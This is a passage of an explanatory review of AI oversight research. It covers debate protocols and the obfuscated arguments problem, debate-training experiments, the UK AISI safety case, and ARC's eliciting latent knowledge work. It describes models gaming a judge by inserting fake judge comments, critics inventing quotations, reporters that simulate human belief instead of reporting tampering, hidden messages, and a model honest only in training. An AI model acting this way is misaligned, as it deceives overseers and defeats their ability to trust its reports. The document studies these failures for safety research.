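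In theory, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. Computer scientists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved that the two differ. In practice, an argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out in full, or robust enough that a few mistakes don't matter. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 50 steps are flawed, checking fewer than 60 random steps of a failed argument gives a 95% chance of finding a flaw.

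Even this conclusion was not fully proved. Barnes told Filan that the proofs had become "a bit of a headache" and that she had more or less given up on them. The reasoning is simple when every step of an argument has to be true, but less clear when some steps offer alternatives, so that one can fail without invalidating the rest.

The post contains a counterexample to one set of rules, not a proof that every form of debate fails, and Barnes and Christiano don't claim otherwise. They write that they "can't see a way" to separate the bad arguments from the good. They also say that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computing. Barnes and Christiano's own contribution was to observe that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

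The construction requires that the debaters have limited power and that the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that a real flaw would have been found by now. One reader suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument looks obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might rest on experience, such as a feeling that one approach to a problem tends to get messy.

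### What Barnes and Christiano did next

Debate suits knowledge that someone can justify step by step. But a physicist may also know from hundreds of problems that arguments from energy usually work better than arguments from forces, and she can't prove this to a layperson without going back through those problems. A trained model would know many things this way.

Barnes and Christiano therefore turned to an idea they called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. A computer searches for written guidance that helps people label the training examples correctly, and people also judge whether the guidance is plausible on its own. Suppose every husky in a set of photographs is standing in snow. An ordinary network might learn to call any dog in snow a husky. Guidance to do the same would fit the photographs, but people would reject it in favour of guidance about fur and ears. Barnes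 told Filan that they had no version that seemed likely to work. According to the post, machine-learning experiments or theory would be a better way to study such ideas than experiments with people. By the time of the interview, Barnes was no longer working on debate.

Of the results so far, this one has the clearest claim to have made its discoverers stop working on debate. Barnes said they moved on because they were "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation". They were also influenced by other circumstances. Christiano had left OpenAI and was starting a new organisation, and Barnes said that the two of them had mostly not expected to train AI systems by debate. They used it as a convenient way to study iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team. Amplification has a version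 of the same problem, because the person may split a question into parts that the assistants can't answer. Leaving debate therefore didn't require giving up their goal of getting a model to tell people everything it knows. Christiano's next project, on eliciting latent knowledge, pursued that goal directly.

Irving kept working on debate and, according to Barnes, was more inclined to think that people would use something like it. He co-wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, from the AI company Anthropic, also built on the original proposal. The agenda as a whole does not meet the first test for abandonment, even though two of its leading researchers left it.

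### Ngo's case for continuing

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the work with Barnes and Christiano, replied in January 2021 that debate was probably the most exciting direction in safety research. He gave several reasons not to be discouraged.

Ngo first questioned the evidence. He noted that the puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with physics doctorates, and that someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't assess a different approach. He suggested that top physicists might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. This is a fair criticism, and it fits Barnes's own doubts about the result. But practice would also help dishonest debaters, and neither the 2020 post nor Ngo's reply shows which side would gain more.

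Ngo also pointed out that the experiments didn't let debaters make predictions and test them. He thought this mattered because people argued for thousands of years with little progress outside mathematics, then made rapid progress once they began testing predictions. He is clearly right about the ice cube question. Anyone can melt an ice cube in a glass of water and watch the level, which refutes a false answer without anyone finding the flawed step. But debate is most needed where people can't check the answer this way. For example, nobody can carry out an AI's plan just to see whether it would lead to a disaster. Testing predictions about smaller parts of the plan might still help, if someone knows which parts to test.

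His last argument was that OpenAI's team expected too much. Even a cooperative person can't put everything she knows into words, so a method that reliably drew out part of a model's knowledge would be valuable, and for safety it might be enough to detect catastrophes. This is his best point, because it gives up the goal that the counterexample defeats and sets a weaker one. However, the weaker goal is safe only if the judge can tell which answers to trust. Irving and colleagues made the same distinction in 2018, when they wrote, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." A debate does no damage if both sides end up admitting that the question is too hard, but an obfuscated argument is dangerous because the judge may take it for a sound one.

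## Debate protocols and experiments after the obfuscated arguments problem

Barnes and Christiano's result also showed that a better protocol, or set of debate rules, must let the honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, and can't depend on finding a flaw that neither side can find. Irving worked on such protocols with Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras and others. Their first protocol required debaters to write out the whole argument, and they later changed what the second debater has to do.

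### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. Roughly, one debater writes out a complete argument, the other points to a wrong step, and a person checks that step. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so for a long legal contract, a human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

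This works because every step is written out, so an honest debater can check each one. But someone has to be able to write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. In later work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to making a programmer document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation answers any plausible criticism in advance.

Doubly-efficient debate does away with recursion, so it doesn't make recursive debate safe. Many honest arguments, including some answers to the 2019 physics puzzles, are too long to write out comfortably. Recursive debate avoids writing them out in full by splitting a claim into subclaims and expanding only the disputed one.

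### How prover-estimator debate works

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate and gave the second debater an easier job. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover gets a small initial reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with the prover's answer. Beyond that, the prover can expect to gain only by saying whether an estimate is too high or too low and then showing that it is. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.

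1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
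4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random and works out whether the main claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the earlier estimate. If it said "too high", it earns the estimate minus the result.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

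Suppose the prover claims that a program with three parts has no bugs. Both debaters know that exactly one part has a bug, but neither can tell which. Under the old rules the opponent had to choose one part to attack, so the dishonest prover won two times out of three.

Under the new rules, the estimator gives the program a 0% chance of being free of bugs, so the prover gets no initial reward. The estimator then gives each of the three parts a 67% chance of being sound, because one is faulty and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. These estimates agree with the first one, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. It now has to pick a part and say whether 67% is too low or too high. Answering "too low" gains it 1/3 in two cases out of three and loses it 2/3 in the other, for an average of zero. "Too high" also averages zero. The estimator never finds the bug, but it doesn't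 have to, because the prover can't tell where the estimates are wrong.

Now suppose that all three parts are sound and the prover knows it, but the estimator gives the program only a 40% chance. To stay consistent, the estimator can give each part a 20% chance of being the faulty one, and so an 80% chance of being sound. The prover picks any part and says "too low". A person confirms that the part is sound, and the prover earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

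The estimator would have an incentive to do this if the initial reward it saves were large, so the protocol makes early rounds worth less than later ones. In this example, the initial reward is 1/9, the middle round counts for 1/3 and the last for 1. By doubting the program, the estimator lowers the prover's average initial reward from 0.11 to 0.04, but then loses 0.2.

### Stability and the theorem

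With 100 parts instead of three, the estimator could express the same doubt by taking only 0.6 percentage points off each part. The prover would then earn just 0.006 for exposing it. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about how much small errors can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator is off by at most ε on each subclaim,

Probability that the main claim comes out wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

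If the main claim needs every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, which is 3 for the program above. If it needs only two out of three witnesses to be right, and all three are, ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

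The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels of splitting.

- **An honest prover can win.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
- **A dishonest prover can't gain by it.** For every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1), plus an error η. The estimator needs more computing than the prover, but only by a bounded factor.

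The second part doesn't assume stability, so the protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when they are true. An honest argument fails if a small error anywhere in it could overturn the conclusion. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, and the contracts that motivated the 2023 paper are another. The paper cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the debate. If an argument has about 1,000 steps that all have to be right, and it is halved ten times, then ρ = 2 and training needs on the order of 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random. If each claim instead rests on a majority of three true subclaims, then ρ = 1.5, and ten levels cover 59,049 pieces of evidence but need only on the order of 58 debates.

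Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making debaters write computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Whether any protocol could work without stability is an open question. The physics puzzles from 2019 probably lack stability, because one wrong step can reverse the answer.

The computation the estimator needs is another limit. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce such an estimator.

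The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project later, found and fixed the error. The corrected version, from July 2026, says that the protocol "mitigates" the obfuscated arguments problem, which is more accurate than the title's claim that it avoids the problem.

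### Experiments with people and models as judges

The early experiments tested whether any form of debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. They did not test recursive debate. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long reading passages in one or two turns, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) let debates run longer, for 2.7 rounds on average, and let judges ask questions. Judges did better than with a single "consultant" arguing for one answer, but only when the debaters were people, not GPT-4.

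*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. However, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so the judge may have benefited mostly from their quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks without hidden texts. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

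In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the condition under which debate helps. A strong model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with letting only the solver argue for its answer. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight even if one is more common.

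| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to summarise the critic's view without checking it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a law. They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, since one critique gave nearly all the benefit. In theory, debate should be most useful when it goes many levels deep,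 which these tasks don't seem to need.

The largest recent study with people is Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns per side. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

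Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single consultant. The rise is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and in 2019 OpenAI's team had hoped for more than 90%. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues add that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant.

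Results with AI judges were mixed in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly beforehand, so the debates provided less new information.

### Training models to debate

The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems by debate, and researchers can't test whether that works just by showing debates to a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early attempt to test the training and, like earlier experiments, used reading passages. Google DeepMind ran a much larger test two years later. The researchers included Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah, who had earlier turned away from inferring values from behaviour.

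In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions, and its votes were the only reward for correctness. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, a copy of the model also wrote a short critique and earned whatever share of the votes the solver lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

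The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

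Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues write that fooling the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage, so extra rounds may be more useful in training than Elasky's results suggest. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

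In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debaters directly, using questions about reading passages and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, very small by current standards. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

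Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural rather than a result of the experiment's scale, but their evidence doesn't show this. The prover hardly changed during training, so it never learned to play the game, and they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They also trained the estimator on the true answers to subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards it based on the prover's losses. But they are right that a theorem about ideal play doesn't show that training will produce such play.

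### Whether trained debaters obfuscate

No obfuscated arguments were reported in these training experiments. The evidence that debaters use them still comes from the 2019 work with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in that work, and take this as a sign that trained debaters may come to use them in some settings.

The newer experiments were unlikely to find obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation, and their debates were too shallow for long chains of subclaims. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic could read the whole solution and the judge decided only whether the final answer was right. The solver skipped steps, which can hide an error, but the critic learned to point this out. Models found much easier ways to win, such as writing long critiques and inventing quotations. A model may have no reason to construct an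 argument with an unfindable flaw while the judge still believes confident lies. Obfuscation could become a problem later, once better judges and rules stop the easier tricks from working.

A proper test would use deep debates on questions whose answers the researchers know, and arguments with flaws that neither debater can find. The researchers would compare how often the judge accepts a flawed argument under the old rules and under prover-estimator debate.

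### Debate in the UK AI Security Institute's safety case

Irving was working at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) when he helped design prover-estimator debate. AISI used the protocol in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting.

In a summary of the sketch, UK AISI gives four requirements for rewarding the right behaviour: debate, a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees about exploration. The exploration guarantees are necessary because training can't reinforce a good strategy that the model never tries. Training would then have to continue while the system is in use, so that the system keeps behaving as it did in earlier training. Even then, the argument covers only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake is a disaster.

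The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better ones before they can rely on it. Prover-estimator debate meets the requirement about obfuscation only for stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name two more gaps: people make systematic errors, and debaters might hide information in their choice of subclaims. UK AISI has also published open problems for other researchers, including reducing the computation the estimator needs and restoring the counterarguments and cross-examination that prover-estimator debate dropped.

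*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases in general. In industries where failures kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used them to justify finished systems. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because AISI used the gaps in the sketch to decide what to research next.

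### Debate research in 2026 and its critics

Debate is an active research area in 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) studies how much human judgement a debate needs. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) looks for protocols that need only one prover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) proposes another protocol and still describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for the earlier ones.

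Much of the recent criticism concerns the judge. It doesn't help that both debaters can find a flaw if the judge prefers the wrong argument anyway. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) has a model write speeches that share the same evidence and conclusion but connect them in different ways. A change in the verdict therefore can't come from new facts. The theorems about debate don't address this problem, because they treat human judgement as the standard of truth.

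One proposed remedy is to use several judges with different biases. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in their study. No such method significantly helped groups of AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even if they had been more confident. The pattern reversed when the judges were dissimilar.

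## Counterexamples to methods for eliciting latent knowledge

A debate can help a judge only with arguments she can follow. After he stopped working on debate, Christiano asked how to train a model to report what it knows in cases where nobody can check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem, known as ELK, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first technical report of his new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They argue that debate and similar methods would fall short even if they worked as well as anyone could hope, an assumption that sets aside the obfuscated arguments problem.

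### A vault, a diamond and two reporters

In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. People can see the diamond through a camera but can't follow what the machinery does. The AI relies on a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given a video of the room and a proposed series of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for plans that lead to such videos.

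A plan may lead to a good video because the diamond is safe, or because the plan puts a fake on the pedestal or a screen in front of the camera. If the plan uses such a trick, the predictor's calculations must reflect it somehow, since otherwise the predictor couldn't have predicted the video. To extract this latent knowledge, the builders add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

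Two very different reporters do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
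| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber puts up a perfect screen and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes | No, because people would label it wrongly |

The two fit the training data equally well. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits better, because it copies their mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* that training a language model on people's judgements doesn't favour true answers over answers the questioner believes are true. Armstrong and Mindermann had found a similar ambiguity in people, whose behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes. Researchers have more options with a reporter than with a person, because they can inspect its calculations and change how they train it.

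### One coherent story is enough

Christiano alternates between proposals and counterexamples, a method he and his colleagues describe as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a scenario in which it produces a bad reporter. The scenario can be very unlikely, as long as it is coherent. The builder can object that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would actually produce the right reporter. If the objections fail, the builder needs a new strategy.

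The breaker must also show that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, that the model understood the question, and that the model knew the correct answer. The report does not formally define knowledge and considers only clear cases, such as a predictor that correctly predicts the picture because it has worked out how a fake diamond would look.

Most of the stories use Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator would search all those points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real network to be this tidy, but they think a good strategy shouldn't fail just because a predictor works this way.

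### Better labels

The first proposals are meant to improve the training data. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator exploits weakness 9 and labels the resulting video herself. An observer who thinks only of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 would be fooled, so a reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer and is penalized in training.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100. The reporter's answers match the operator's every time, but it still misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

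The builder then gives people AI assistants to teach them what the predictor has learned. The breaker replies that training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing than training one that can also explain the folding to people. If the same is true of the vault, assistants trained with about as much computing as the predictor can't teach people everything it has learned. ARC counts this as a failure because it wants a method that needs only slightly more computing than training the system without it.

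The last of these proposals uses imitative generalisation, which Barnes and Christiano took up after debate. It would search for the changes to a person's model of the world that most improve her predictions. But the model that predicts best might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case she couldn't read the answer from it. Matching such a model to human concepts is called ontology identification, and the rest of the report is mostly about it.

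### Penalties on the reporter

If data can't separate the two reporters, a training rule might still favour one because of how that reporter works internally. The builder first proposes a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of a person, while the direct translator needs only a mapping between two sets of concepts. If the simulator takes a million bits and the translator takes 100,000, the penalty favours the translator.

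The breaker makes the predictor bigger. A predictor that describes the room as atoms or fields instead of solid objects needs a longer dictionary, perhaps ten million bits. The model of a person stays at one million bits, so the penalty now favours the simulator.

A penalty on computation looks more promising. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, looking things up also takes a lot of computation, possibly more than reproducing the reasoning a person would need for the training questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier ones, because they couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that would make simulating a person take more computation than translating.

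Another penalty applies to reporters that wait longer before answering. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a fake picture that later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether people will notice the rip, so the penalty favours the translator. The breaker then imagines a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still be stolen. A reporter can finish sooner than the translator by answering "yes" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to believe it is, but that answer will be wrong if the theft goes ahead.

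The builder can also compare answers across cases. In two nearly identical robberies, the tampering might be visible in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably simulating people. The breaker answers that training against such checks may produce a reporter that makes up consistent stories. Nobody knows whether it could do so with little computation, and Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight".

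The work left the researchers more hopeful. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training rule that prefers the direct translator. But several of their penalties seemed to do so in the simplest version of the scenario, and they were no longer sure there was a single fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The report presents a series of strategies and a scenario in which each one fails, but no impossibility theorem.

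### The 2022 prize

At the start of 2022, ARC invited others to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features that a breaker could assume all at once. For example, the predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, as when simple physical laws generate a vast simulation, and the tampering may stay hidden whatever anyone does later. A proposal had to either work in a world with all nine features or show that some of them were impossible or incompatible. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK if the breaker needed something new to defeat it.

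ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. No award came close to the $50,000 maximum ARC had offered for an idea that was new to it and either promising enough or hard enough to break. The number and quality of the entries surprised the organisers, who learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but they wrote that most submissions "explored approaches that we have also considered".

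They sorted about 90% of the submissions into families according to the counterexample that defeated them. Submissions in the first two families below received honourable mentions, and those in the others received prizes. Barnes, working with Nate Thomas, was among the winners in the last family.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state like a dice roll, to choose among stories that fit the video |
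| Penalise reporters that would help someone predict people | Training produces a human simulator with scrambled code |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | The reporter encodes messages in details nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the Moon |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's state is similar | The predictor may store sentences, and adding "not" to one changes its meaning completely |
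| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can use | It may take less information to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compressor itself simulates a person |
| Use the reporter to alter one fact inside the predictor, and check what follows | The reporter treats the alteration as a signal and makes up plausible consequences |
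| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a new way of modelling the world, for which simulating people is easier |

Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor. If so, a modified simulator can usually pass the new test too. The similarity of the proposals is weak evidence that good ideas were running out, because the contestants had all read the same report and were responding to the same nine features.

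### What a worst case can show

Hypothetical counterexamples cannot show whether simulating people is easier than direct translation in trained networks. In its contest announcement, ARC concedes that the situations it describes "may or may not come up in practice".

Christiano, Cotra and Xu defend worst-case reasoning mainly by arguing that a strategy that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They add that researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one by experiment, and that current models may be too weak to show such a failure. Knowing where a strategy would fail also helps experimenters decide what to measure.

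The main argument against judging strategies by counterexamples is that nobody chooses a trained network in order to defeat a strategy. If training nearly always finds the direct translator, the simplest method works and the counterexamples rarely occur. ARC acknowledges that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". It also proposed some toy versions of the problem, including a small grid with a diamond, a robber and two cameras, and saw very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in them. Ngo's defence of debate also applies, since a method that reliably elicits part of what a model knows might be enough to detect a catastrophe.

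In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He calls ARC's theoretical approach a backup plan, which fits that estimate. The estimate justifies having some people work on the worst case, but it gives little reason to reject a method that works on real networks because it fails on an imagined one.

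### From reporters to explanations

By November 2022, ARC was trying to do without a trained reporter. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC considers why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. Normally the reason might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture looks the same but this reason no longer applies. A program with an explanation of the normal cases could flag the swap without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. This method would need a set of examples free of tampering, and someone would have to define "explanation" precisely enough for a program to use.

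ARC didn't expect to prove why a complex network behaves as it does, so it settled for heuristic arguments. These give a best estimate, which later arguments can revise. Someone making such an argument often presumes that two things are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

Prime numbers provide an example. Near one billion, about 1 number in 21 is prime. If the chances for n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 1 value of n in 441. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by three then lowers the estimate. Each argument improves the estimate, but none proves whether both numbers in a particular pair are prime.

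ARC had already moved in this direction because of the counterexamples. In its contest announcement, it wrote that better data probably can't solve ELK and that the training rule has to depend on the model's internal structure. ARC also hoped that the new method would catch a model that behaves well in training and turns against people later, because its reasons for acting would differ between the two cases. It argued that once explanations have a formal definition, finding them becomes a well-posed search problem.

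ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps: define explanations, find them, and check whether a new case fits them. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months and considered the second the most likely to fail. The third also turned out to be hard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal overview by an ARC researcher, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and says that it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

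David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has written a series of posts on the obstacles it faces. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* concerns the second step. Ordinary training uses a network's limited capacity for whatever improves its performance. A search for explanations would have to use capacity to explain a hidden plan to deceive people, even though the plan doesn't affect performance, and use none on countless other things that don't affect it either. The commenter saw no way to make a search do this. The objection is serious because it explains why the step that most worried ARC might fail.

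Scrambled code was a counterexample to one family of prize proposals, and it is a problem for the new agenda too. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network would help. ARC therefore proposes to watch the training and record each new structure as it forms.

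### Predicting a network without running it

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal, which it explains in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs. This would help most with rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, it would take about 10^18 runs on random inputs to see it happen. Someone who knows about the three events can estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

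ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate is only 100/2^n unless someone supplies a structural reason for the pattern. ARC conjectures, in its matching sampling principle, that there is always an explanation short enough to let a mechanistic estimate match sampling in the same computing time. These explanations could be as long and as hard for people to read as the network itself, since only a program would use them.

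ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) contains the strongest result so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and, in the usual version, sets negative results to zero. For MLPs with random weights and n units per layer, the new method matches the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time, provided the depth is fixed and n is large. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. Using as much arithmetic as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It often ran slower than sampling on real hardware, because ARC hadn't seriously tried to optimise it.

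A random network has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. The method also relies on the weights being random, and ARC expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms, still for random MLPs.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He describes the agenda as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to hold, is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and if the work is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding that out within 6 to 12 months. One of his hopes is still to detect a model that tells the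 truth only when it believes it is in training, so ARC has kept the aim of the 2021 report while changing nearly all of its methods.

### Probes on language models

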